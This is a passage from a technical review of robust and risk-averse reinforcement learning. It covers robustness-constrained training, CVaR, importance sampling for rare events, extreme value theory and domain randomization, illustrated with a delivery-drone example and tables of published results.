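| Lava gap, no noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Lava gap, uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Lava gap, adversarial noise | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Lava crossing, no noise | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Lava crossing, uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Lava crossing, adversarial noise | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Moving obstacles, no noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
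| Moving obstacles, uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Moving obstacles, adversarial noise | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The lexicographic agents lost at most 0.02 of base return and performed much better under random noise. These tasks evidently have policies that earn nearly the best base return and are much safer, like the longer path through the forest. Part of the advantage under uniform noise comes from training on that noise, but agents trained on Gaussian noise also did well under it, scoring 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 on the three tasks.

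SA-PPO did better in all three tasks when an adversary chose the noise, though it lost 0.07 of base return in the lava crossing. With a different learning algorithm, A2C, the lexicographic method gave almost no protection from the adversary in the lava crossing, with scores between 0.01 and 0.09, compared with 0.06 for ordinary training. This is unsurprising because the method trains on random noise. The researchers acknowledge that approaches that learn a model of the environment and can then filter out the noise might do better where formal guarantees are not needed.

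### Limiting the loss from false observations

Andam and colleagues maximize base return subject to a constraint on robustness. In their setting, an attacker can change each number in the observation by a small amount at every step. They try two kinds of constraint.

The first, called RaC-Mono, requires that no update lower the worst-case return. The floor is whatever the previous policy achieved, so it should rise as training goes on. The second caps the gap at a fraction $\eta$ of the current policy's base return:

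$$B(\pi)-W(\pi)\le\eta\,|B(\pi_k)|,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update. With $\eta=0.1$, an attack may lower the return by at most 10%. Two methods use this cap, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial.

Measuring the true worst-case return at every update would mean training a new attacker each time. The methods instead use an upper bound $C(\pi)$ on the gap, which they can compute from runs without any attack, and update the multiplier by

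$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \kappa+\nu\,(C(\pi)-\eta|B(\pi_k)|)\}.$$

For RaC-SA, $C(\pi)$ is essentially the bound from the last section, whose multiplier could be as large as 20,000. If such a loose bound stays above the cap, $\kappa$ keeps rising until it reaches the maximum the researchers set, and the method reverts to training with a fixed weight.

The full bound also includes a term for how much the policy changes in one update. The researchers omit this term to keep training stable. They then prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can violate the constraint. In RaC-SA with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 400 when the action probabilities change by an average of one percentage point. No gap can exceed 200, so the limit gives no assurance in that case.

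The evidence has to come from experiments, and these are unusually thorough. For each method and each of three simulated robots, Andam and colleagues tested 2,328 attackers from three families, each with its own settings, for 1,000 episodes per attacker. They say earlier work used at most a few hundred attackers. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest of the three returns against each family's strongest attacker. "SA" again means a penalty on the largest change in behaviour. WocaR-RL steers the policy towards actions with good worst-case values, and Radial trains it to keep choosing good actions when its observations are wrong.

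| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
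| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

On the half-cheetah, RaC-Mono scored 6% lower than WocaR-RL without an attack but 4,759 points higher under attack. On the walker, RaC-SA scored 6% lower than SA without an attack but 3,465 points higher under attack. Nearly all engineers would accept either tradeoff if they expected attacks with any regularity.

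The hopper was much harder to protect. RaC-SA had 36% less base return than SA and 5% less return under attack, though the second difference is small next to the variation between episodes. RaC-Radial had the highest return under attack, 359 points above SA, but its base return was 938 points lower than SA's. Attacks still reduced RaC-Radial's return by 43%.

A method can lose little return under attack and still perform poorly. On the half-cheetah, an attack lowered Radial's return by only 26 points, the smallest drop in the table, but its base return was the lowest of the eight methods. RaC-Mono lost 665 points but had a higher return than Radial both with and without an attack.

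A cap that shrinks with base return can make this worse. Suppose the slow drone, which earns 8 in calm air and 6 in the gust, had to keep the gap between these returns within 20% of its current base return. The allowed gap would be 1.6, so the drone would have to skip a fifth of its flights. That would lower its base return to 6.4 and the allowed gap to 1.28, so it would have to skip more flights, and this would repeat until it never took off.

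It is also doubtful that the cap did what its name suggests. Andam and colleagues tested tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%, and by matching the scores one can tell which tolerance each policy in the main table used:

| Policy | Tolerated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, RaC-SA | 50% | 4% |
| Half-cheetah, RaC-Radial | 20% | 37% |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 20% | 53% |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 20% | 43% |
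| Walker, RaC-SA | 10% | 33% |
| Walker, RaC-Radial | 10% | 17% |

The comparison is rough because the constraint applies to discounted returns, while the tests add up rewards over whole episodes. Still, five of the six policies lost more than the stated limit, and the sixth lost far less. A tighter limit did not reliably give a more robust policy. Under one family of attacks, RaC-Radial on the half-cheetah scored 888 with a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 with 20%. The tolerance $\eta$ is therefore better treated as a setting to tune than as a guarantee about the final policy.

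The adjustable multiplier is meant to save the designer from searching for the right weight, but the researchers still searched over its learning rate, its maximum value and $\eta$. They also chose which policies to report partly by their performance under attack. They did this for every method, so it doesn't obviously favour the new ones, but the reported returns under attack may be somewhat higher than a fresh training run would give. The table compares only robust methods. Without a policy trained purely for base return, it can't show how much base return each method gives up in total.

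### Robustness first, base return second

Reversing the priority means maximizing worst-case return first, then choosing the policy that performs best elsewhere among those that reach the maximum. The best-effort policies of Abate and colleagues do this when worst-case returns tie exactly. Their method runs robust value iteration and keeps every action that ties for the best worst-case value. It then runs value iteration again with only those actions, under the most favourable model in the uncertainty set. If several policies still tie, it compares how fast their returns improve as the model moves away from the worst case. Abate and colleagues prove that a best-effort policy with the highest worst-case return always exists when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular.

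One test of the idea used a slippery grid, where the agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. For each direction, the agent has two versions of the same move. One slips with a fixed probability $p$, and the other with a probability anywhere from some lower value up to $p$. Both have the same worst case, but the second is never worse than the first and is usually better. PRISM, a widely used program for solving such problems, tended to pick whichever version came first in the input file. On a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the better move in 85% of states when that move came first and in 21% when it came last. The second pass raised both figures to 100% and added about 11% to the running time.

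Tie-breaking doesn't help the delivery drone, because flying slowly is the only policy that reaches the highest worst-case return. Exact ties are probably also rare when a neural network estimates the values. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly as robust as the best, which would make it much more useful. A designer with a specific base environment in mind might also prefer to run the second pass on that environment, since the drone may almost never encounter the most favourable model.

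### Guarantees for every run

These constraints all limit averages, so none of them would stop the drone from crashing in 11% of gusts. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, limiting the peak cost instead of the accumulated cost. It shows that strong duality can then fail even if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. Optimizing with a multiplier may therefore miss the best policy, and the paper recommends other methods.

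Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so that good behaviour in one state cannot make up for danger in another. When there are too many states to list, a neural network has to supply the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this network can penalize safe states because they resemble nearby dangerous ones, and how, as the policy changes, it can stop penalizing states that are still dangerous. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the network.

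Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, require a guarantee for every possible run and maximize the expected result among the strategies that provide it. They call this beyond worst-case synthesis. Their example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes and would like the trip to be short on average:

| Strategy | Expected time | Always within 60 minutes? |
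|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 minutes | No, heavy traffic can make it longer |
| Bicycle | 45 minutes | Yes |
| Try the train; after three delays in a row, go home and cycle | about 37.5 minutes | Yes, at most 58 minutes |

Cycling takes 12 minutes a day longer than taking the car. The third strategy gives the same guarantee but adds about 4.5 minutes. It requires memory, because the commuter has to count the delays to know when to give up on the train. The commuter uses the spare time before the deadline to try the train, which usually goes well, but always keeps enough time for the safe option. A drone could similarly fly fast as long as it can still slow down safely, but only if it gets some warning before the gust.

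The drone in the running example gets no such warning, so it must never fly fast if every flight is to earn at least −50. Its base return is then 8, compared with 8.22 when the same floor applied to the average return. The stricter rule reduces crashes from 11% of gusts to none and lowers the base return by only 0.22 points. A company that had looked only at average returns might never have noticed how small this reduction was.

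In this framework, the expected result comes from a model of normal conditions, and the guarantee must also cover events that the model gives zero probability. That suits rare dangers better than a chi-square set, which leaves such events out. However, it requires more computation. For travel-time problems like the commuter's, finding the strategy with the best worst case takes polynomial time, but taking the expected time into account as well makes the problem NP-hard. The known algorithm's running time grows with the size of the numbers involved, such as the deadline in minutes, and so can the memory a strategy needs.

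The guarantee also covers only the conditions the designers included in the model. The commuter may still be late if they left out a closed road. If they included a hurricane that no drone survives, no strategy can meet the requirement, so they must lower the threshold or remove the hurricane from the model, and accept the risk it poses.

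## Learning from dangerous conditions that seldom occur

Engineers can weigh or constrain a policy's performance in the gust only if they know how well it performs there. When gusts are rare, they may not learn this from ordinary training.

Suppose that one flight in 1,000 meets a gust, and that the company raises the penalty for a crash from 500 to 5,000 because a falling drone could injure someone. The average return of flying fast is then

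$$0.999\times10-0.001\times5000=4.99,$$

while flying slowly averages about 8.00. Flying slowly is now better even on average.

A learner that judges flying fast from 100 training flights will probably reach the opposite conclusion. There is a 90% chance that none of the flights meets a gust, which makes flying fast appear to be worth 10. One gust lowers the estimate to about −40, and two lower it to about −90. The standard error after $N$ flights is about $158/\sqrt N$, so reducing it to one point takes about 25,000 flights. With much less data than that, the company could easily end up with a drone that flies fast and crashes in its first gust because the learner had too little experience, not because robustness would have required giving up much performance.

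### High average scores can hide failures in rare cases

*Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in tasks where common and rare cases need not conflict. In one task, an agent in a simulated room must lift whichever of three objects an instruction names. The simulator draws the three objects from a set of 50, and each object's probability is inversely proportional to the cube of its frequency rank. On the first draw, the most common object has a probability of about 83% and the least common about one in 150,000. A single policy could lift all 50 correctly, because the instruction always names the right one.

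A standard agent succeeded in at least 97% of training episodes. With only the ten rarest objects in the room, it succeeded in 59%, while guessing would succeed in about 33%. In a second task, which required finding objects on a set of maps, the agent scored 85% in training but only 24% on the rarest targets in the rarest maps.

The researchers also trained an ordinary image classifier on a simpler task, choosing between two objects. On rare objects, the classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 66% for a reinforcement-learning agent. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the skewed data rather than from learning by trial and error.

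Some changes to training helped a little. Replaying surprising experiences more often raised an agent's score on rare objects from 36% to 44% in a harder version of the lifting task. Training the agent to reconstruct the images and words it received raised its score on rare objects from 59% to 66% in the original lifting task. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so small differences are unreliable. None of the changes worked nearly as well as training on all objects equally often.

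### Making rare events common in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can produce gusts as often as they like. Importance sampling lets them do this without changing the average that training maximizes. It multiplies each outcome by the weight

$$w=\frac{\text{true probability of the condition}}{\text{simulated probability of the condition}}.$$

Suppose that half of the simulated flights meet a gust. A flight in a gust then has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, and a calm flight has a weight of $0.999/0.5=1.998$. If 50 of 100 fast flights meet a gust, the estimated value of flying fast is

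$$\frac{50\times0.002\times(-5000)+50\times1.998\times10}{100}=4.99,$$

which is exactly right. The split between gusts and calm air will usually be slightly uneven, but the standard error after 100 flights is only about 1.5 points, compared with 16 without importance sampling. About 225 flights now give the accuracy that previously took 25,000.

Leaving out the weights changes the objective. With the original crash penalty of 500, flying fast has the better true average, 9.49 against 8.00. If half of the training flights meet a gust and all flights count equally, flying fast averages −245 and flying slowly 7, so training selects the slow drone. Training this way is the same as maximizing the weighted objective from earlier with $\lambda=0.5$. The company may well prefer the slow drone, but it should choose $\lambda$ deliberately rather than let the share of gusts in the simulator determine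 it.

Importance sampling also requires knowing the true probability of the rare condition. Suppose the engineers believe that gusts hit one flight in 1,000 when they really hit one in 200. Every gust then gets a fifth of the weight it should. With a crash penalty of 500, that error makes flying fast look better on average, even though flying slowly is better.

The weights can make the estimate unstable if the simulator samples gusts separately at every step. Suppose the true probability of a gust is 0.001 per step and the simulated probability is 0.1. About 90% of real 100-step flights would have no gust, compared with only one in 38,000 simulated flights. Each gust-free simulated flight has a weight of $(0.999/0.9)^{100}$, or about 34,000, so the estimate jumps whenever one occurs. Sampling the wind once per flight avoids this problem.

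### Choosing how often to simulate the danger

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) develop an algorithm that finds, as it learns, a good rate for simulating rare events. They consider events that happen independently of the agent's actions, such as a gust that rolls a robot over. They assume that the designer knows the event's true probability and can change only that probability in the simulator.

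Their algorithm simulates the event in proportion to how much it contributes to the value of a state. If $T$ is the part of the value that comes from the rare event and $U$ is the rest, the simulated probability is

$$\frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}.$$

For the fast drone with a crash penalty of 5,000, $T=-5$ and $U=9.99$, so about a third of the simulated flights should include a gust. The algorithm starts with a gust rate of one half and adjusts it as its estimates of $T$ and $U$ improve.

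The researchers compared their algorithm with temporal-difference learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of a state's value after each step by using the estimated value of the next state. On small random problems with an event probability of 0.001, they gave the standard method 2,300 steps for each step their algorithm took, enough for a 90% chance that the event would occur at least once. Their algorithm still produced more accurate estimates.

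They also simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and the network had no spare links, so any failure cut off some of the traffic. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days per link. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the standard method's fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. This speed matters because each simulated decade takes a lot of computation. However, the algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy, so it can show that a network without spare links is a bad idea but doesn't design a better one.

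*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the approach to learning a policy. It alternates between using importance weights to improve the policy and adjusting the simulator's probabilities to make the policy updates less noisy. The designer does not have to know in advance which conditions are important.

One test of OFFER used a version of the mountain car task, where a car has to learn when to drive forwards and backwards. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger, so these episodes accounted for most of the average penalty. Ordinary training improved the car's driving in normal episodes but barely improved the overall average. OFFER learned to simulate the shifted landscape in about 80% of episodes and did much better overall, though it learned normal driving more slowly.

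In another version, the car could not detect which landscape it was in, so it had to drive the same way in both. OFFER simulated the rare, shifted landscape about 90% of the time. It again started more slowly than ordinary training on normal episodes but soon caught up, because the two landscapes were similar enough that learning on one helped on the other.

Some learners have no simulator whose probabilities can be adjusted. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) proves that, for systems with finitely many states, a form of temporal-difference learning can estimate rare-event quantities far more efficiently than averaging over whole runs. The method pools what happens after each visit to a state, regardless of how the run reached it. This should help most when a disaster develops over many steps, and much less when the cause is a sudden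 gust.

### From the average to the worst outcomes

Importance sampling gives a better estimate of the average, but the average may still favour a policy that is dangerous in the gust. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, lets the designer move the objective towards the worst outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid R\le q_\alpha],$$

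where $R$ is the return of a run and $q_\alpha$ is the cutoff for the worst fraction $\alpha$. For the delivery drone, with the original crash penalty of 500 and one gust in 1,000 flights, the values are:

| Level $\alpha$ | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.49 | 8.00 |
| 0.25 | 7.96 | 7.99 |
| 0.05 | −0.20 | 7.96 |
| 0.01 | −41 | 7.80 |
| 0.001 | −500 | 6 |

At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha=0.001$ it is the return in the gust. In between, the gust's weight is $1/\alpha$ times its real frequency. At $\alpha=0.05$, for example, the drone trains as if 2% of flights met a gust. The preferred policy changes from fast to slow as $\alpha$ falls below about 0.25.

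Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied CVaR to uncertainty about a simulated robot's physical properties. Their experiments on a one-legged hopper repeated three steps:

1. Draw 240 versions of the robot that differ in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia.
2. Run the current policy once on each version.
3. Update the policy using only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the runs.

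For the first 100 of 200 rounds they used every run, because starting with a small fraction made learning unstable. They then tested the policies on a grid of different robots:

| Fraction of runs used | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

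Training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing this to the worst 5% lowered the mean by almost another 6% and also lowered the 10th percentile, possibly because it left only 12 runs for each update.

The means cover a range of robots, so they do not measure return in the base environment. In a simpler test that varied only the torso mass, the researchers found that training on the worst 10% caused almost no loss of performance at any mass. By contrast, a policy trained only on the average robot scored a mean of 1,710 on the full grid, with a 10th percentile of 414. Making the policy robust to these variations seems to have reduced its performance very little.

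However, these variations were not rare. A condition that affects one robot in 1,000 would be missing from 79% of batches of 240, and selecting the worst runs from those batches cannot help.

### Why training on the worst runs can fail

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identify two weaknesses in standard CVaR training, which updates the policy using only the worst runs in each batch. First, it wastes data. At a level of 0.05, it uses only 20 runs from a batch of 400, and at 0.01 it uses only four. Second, it can ignore good strategies because it discards the runs that go well. Greenberg and colleagues call this second weakness "blindness to success".

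In one maze example, an agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to a maximum of 32. A short path passes a spot where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average. The expected loss of 6.4 points is smaller than the loss from the extra steps on a longer, unguarded path. The short path therefore has the best average return, but the long path does best in the worst 5% of runs.

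Standard CVaR training never learned to prefer the long path. It did learn to avoid the guard, and at one point the agent took the long path in as many as half of the training episodes. But none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so none affected the updates. In the worst episodes, the agent wandered around without reaching the goal, and most of the time these episodes all returned −32. The update weights each episode by the difference between its return and the cutoff for the worst 5%. When the returns were all equal, this difference was zero for every episode used, so learning stopped. Larger batches do not solve this, since they make it even less likely that a good episode falls among the worst 5% by chance.

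Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, makes two changes:

- **A gradual start.** Training begins with the ordinary average and lowers $\alpha$ to its target over the first 80% of training, so the policy can first learn from successful runs.
- **More dangerous conditions.** After each batch, the method looks at the conditions in the worst runs and shifts the simulator's probabilities towards them. It uses importance weights to correct for the shift and still draws a fifth of the runs from the original conditions, in case other conditions become dangerous as the policy changes.

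In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined the gradual start with the extra danger. With only the gradual start, it learned the risky short path because it spent too long maximizing the average. With only the extra danger, it still overlooked the long path.

In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. The agent trained with CeSoR kept a greater distance and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with ordinary training. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on these worst runs, which it is designed to improve.

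CeSoR's effect on ordinary performance is clearest in a task where an agent rents servers to handle user requests. Demand peaks suddenly in about one hour out of 72. Compared with ordinary training, CeSoR raised the average cost by 7% and lowered the average cost of the worst 1% of hours by 44%. The CeSoR agent normally kept five servers and added more when a peak arrived. The agent from ordinary training kept four, and the agent from standard CVaR training kept eight at all times.

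The reported differences imply that standard CVaR training raised the average cost by about 60% and lowered the cost of the worst hours by only about 33%. Most of the increase came from poor training, so anyone who had tried only this method would have overestimated how much protection against peaks raises the average cost.

### Estimating losses beyond the data

Sometimes engineers don't know which conditions lead to disaster, so they can't simulate them more often. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate very large losses from moderately large ones. For many probability distributions, the amount $y$ by which a loss exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

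$$P(\text{excess}\le y)\approx1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes the typical size of the excesses, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly very large losses become less likely. A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. An engineer can estimate both from, say, the worst 10% of runs, then use them to calculate the average loss over the worst 0.1%.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter $\xi$, and a modest error in $\xi$ can double it. If 10% of losses exceed 20 and $\sigma=5$, the estimated average loss over the worst 0.1% of runs is about 98 for $\xi=0.3$, 139 for $\xi=0.4$ and 210 for $\xi=0.5$.

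*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses this approach to train policies. In one experiment, a financial institution has sold an option on a stock and can buy other options to protect itself against large price moves. The protection is expensive, so the policy must choose what share of this risk to offset. The aim is to minimize the average loss over the worst 0.1% of outcomes. With 1,000 simulated price histories, a plain average of the worst 0.1% would use only one history.

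A brute-force calculation with a million histories for each of several shares put the best share at about 60%. The extreme-value method came closer to this than plain averaging, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 histories per update than with 10,000. Neither method found the best share exactly. The policy in this experiment has only one parameter. The extreme-value method has to simulate a new batch for each parameter at every update, so it is impractical for large neural networks.

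Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, made the idea work with neural networks. Their method learns a distribution of returns for each state and action, and uses a generalized Pareto distribution for the worst 4%. They tested it on simulated robots that had a 5% chance of a large penalty at each step in a risky condition, such as running too fast. The table compares it with D-SAC, the risk-averse method that earned the most reward on each robot:

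| Robot | Time in risky condition: D-SAC → extreme-value method | Total reward: D-SAC → extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 27.4% → 2.9% | 1,522 → 1,502 |
| Hopper | 50.5% → 3.7% | 374 → 257 |
| Walker | 20.2% → 3.0% | 588 → 173 |

Avoiding the risk reduced the reward by only about 1% on the half-cheetah. On the walker it reduced the reward by about 70%, although D-SAC's reward there varied greatly between training runs. Better modelling of rare losses can make a policy safer, but it doesn't remove a conflict between safety and performance where one exists.

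Extreme value theory also assumes that very large losses follow the same pattern as moderately large ones. That is plausible for price moves, which come in all sizes, but much less so for the delivery drone. If 1,000 calm flights all have returns between 9 and 11, extrapolating from the tail might predict a return of 8 for a very bad flight, and nothing in the data would indicate that the drone could crash.

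## Widening the training conditions with domain randomization

Engineers who don't know which conditions are dangerous can still train a policy in a wide variety of conditions and hope that the dangerous ones are among them. Domain randomization does this by training one policy in simulators whose physical parameters change from run to run. Robotics engineers use it mainly because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy that works in many slightly wrong simulators is more likely to work on the real machine. Training repeats three steps:

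1. Draw a set of parameters, such as mass, friction, motor strength and the delay between a command and its effect, from a distribution $\rho$ that the designer has chosen.
2. Run the policy for one episode in a simulator with those parameters.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise its average return.

The objective is the average return over models, as described earlier. Here the model's parameters stay fixed for a whole episode, without the shortcut of redrawing them in every state, so a policy with memory could learn how heavy its drone is from the first few seconds of flight.

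The ranges can be wide. *CycleRL* (2026) trained a controller for a self-balancing bicycle on masses from 15 to 45 kg, although the real bicycle weighs 25 kg. It also varied the height of the centre of mass, tyre friction, motor strength and sensor noise. For linear systems, *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) found that drawing new parameters at every update gave better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed set of simulated systems.

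### The ranges act as weights

The range of conditions used in training determines both which conditions the policy must handle and how much each one counts. Suppose the delivery drone's engineers draw a wind speed between 0 and 20 metres per second for each flight, with every speed equally likely, and any wind above 15 has the same effect as the gust. A quarter of the training flights then include a gust. If only one real flight in 1,000 does, gusts count 250 times as much in training as in deployment.

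As with the oversampled gusts in the last section, the engineers have in effect set $\lambda$, here to 0.75, so training selects the slow drone even though the fast one has the better average on real flights. A small change in the range can also change which drone training selects. Training would select the fast drone if the range ended at 15, but extending it to 15.1 would put gusts in about 0.7% of flights, enough for training to select the slow one.

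The engineers could correct the imbalance with importance weights. They could also draw most values from near the base and only a few from the extremes. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of methods for training robots, points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. It recommends reporting performance for separate groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

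### Why breadth can lower base return

Suppose the drone must choose how far from a wall to start braking, without knowing its mass. It needs 10 metres at the base mass, and this distance grows in proportion to the mass. It loses one point for each metre of unnecessary braking and 500 points for a crash. If training includes masses up to 10% above or below the base value, the best policy starts braking at 11 metres and loses one point at the base mass. If the masses vary by up to 50%, it starts at 15 metres and loses five points. Although the objective is an average, the crash penalty is so large that the best policy brakes early enough for the heaviest drone in the range.

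Wide ranges can lower base return even when no such compromise is necessary, because the network has to learn more behaviours in the same amount of training. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both a harder learning problem and potentially more conservative policies as effects of wide ranges.

The policy also gets less practice near the base values. If five parameters vary independently and half of each one's range is close to its base value, only one episode in 32 has all five close to their base values. Longer training or a larger network might recover the return lost to poor learning, but neither would help a drone that must brake early because it doesn't know its mass.

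### Five breadths on 18 control tasks

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the breadth of the training conditions on 18 simulated tasks, including walking, hopping and balancing a pole. They used three algorithms: PPO, which learns only from its latest runs; SAC, which also reuses old ones; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

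The researchers trained each algorithm without randomization and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges for body mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's parts. They then tested the policies, without further training, in two groups of 15 environments. In the near-base group, every parameter was within its narrow range. In the shifted group, every parameter was outside its narrow range but within its broad one. The last two columns of the table show how often all five parameters would fall in each test group's region in a training episode, assuming independent draws.

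| Breadth | Mass, relative to base | Length, relative to base | Episodes like the near-base test | Episodes like the shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.95–1.05 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.90–1.10 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.85–1.15 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.16% | 0.19% |

In the near-base test, narrow randomization often did better than no randomization, but widening the ranges further could reduce this gain. The policies without randomization had trained only at the exact base values, and the test environments differed slightly from those values. The result therefore shows that narrow randomization helps with small deviations, not that it raises return at the base values.

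In the shifted test, broad and extensive randomization did not consistently beat narrow or moderate randomization, even though the broad and extensive ranges covered every test environment. With extensive randomization, only about one training episode in 500 had all five parameters in the shifted region. The shortage of such episodes can't fully explain the result, because broad randomization produced many more of them and was no more reliable. On a task of spinning an object with a simulated finger, narrow randomization worked well for all three algorithms, although its range included none of the shifted environments.

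No algorithm consistently benefited more than the others. Randomization greatly improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks, but broader ranges lowered performance for several combinations of task and algorithm.

The test results come from the best training run for each setting, with six runs in the main comparison. They show what an engineer could achieve by training several policies and keeping the best, but not how often training failed. If wide ranges make training less reliable, an engineer who can do only one run may lose more performance than these results suggest.

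Training on some disturbances can also help with others. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied domain randomization to a language model that uses software tools. The training included no runtime errors in the tools, yet these errors reduced the model's performance about 27% less than they reduced the performance of a model trained without disturbances. The randomized model retried failed calls more persistently, but randomization didn't affect how well it chose between tools with the same name. A smaller drop under disturbance doesn't by itself show how much performance a model lost in normal conditions.

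### A humanoid with three sets of ranges

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three breadths on a simulated version of TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. They measured the root-mean-square difference between the robot's forward speed and the commanded speed:

| Ranges | Mass and friction, relative to base | Maximum delay | Forward-speed error |
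|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8–1.2 | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Intermediate | 0.6–1.4 | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4–1.6 | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The error was 32% higher with wide ranges than with intermediate ones, which Cha and colleagues attribute to cautious behaviour. Narrow ranges gave the highest error. The researchers trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another, so even the test of normal walking probably included differences that the narrow ranges did not prepare the robot for. Sideways and turning performance hardly changed with the width of the ranges.

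Their main experiment replaced most of the parameter ranges with random forces on the robot's joints and body. A small neural network with random weights generated the forces from the robot's state, and the researchers redrew the weights for each episode. They applied these forces to only half of the simulated robots. The other half had undisturbed dynamics apart from a random delay, which gave the policy regular practice near the base conditions. They found that leaving half of the robots undisturbed was necessary for learning a proper gait.

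In undisturbed tests, the policy trained with random forces tracked forward, backward and sideways speeds more accurately than the one trained with intermediate parameter ranges, and turning speed slightly less accurately. It also coped better with dangers that were absent from both policies' training. With springs added to the simulated joints and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, it still walked at 0.36 m/s, while the policy trained with parameter ranges made no progress. When a real robot crossed a soft gym mat, it fell under every policy trained with parameter ranges and stayed up under every policy trained with random forces. The choice of what to vary therefore mattered at least as much as the range of variation.

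### Racing drones in simulation and in the air

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch. The drones flew a figure-eight course with seven gates and earned reward mainly for progress towards the next gate, so a return of zero roughly means no progress. The researchers first estimated each drone's parameters from flight data, then trained policies while varying every parameter by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained one policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones.

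The simulated figures below come from 1,000 runs in the base environment, which uses the estimated parameter values. The real returns are averages over three 12-second flights.

| Randomization | 3-inch: simulated return (crash rate) | 3-inch: real return | 5-inch: simulated return (crash rate) | 5-inch: real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 (0.6%) | 8.1 | 99.4 (2.0%) | 13.0 |
| 10% | 77.6 (0.3%) | 59.7 | 92.8 (1.5%) | 72.2 |
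| 20% | 69.0 (0.0%) | 55.6 | 88.3 (0.3%) | 71.3 |
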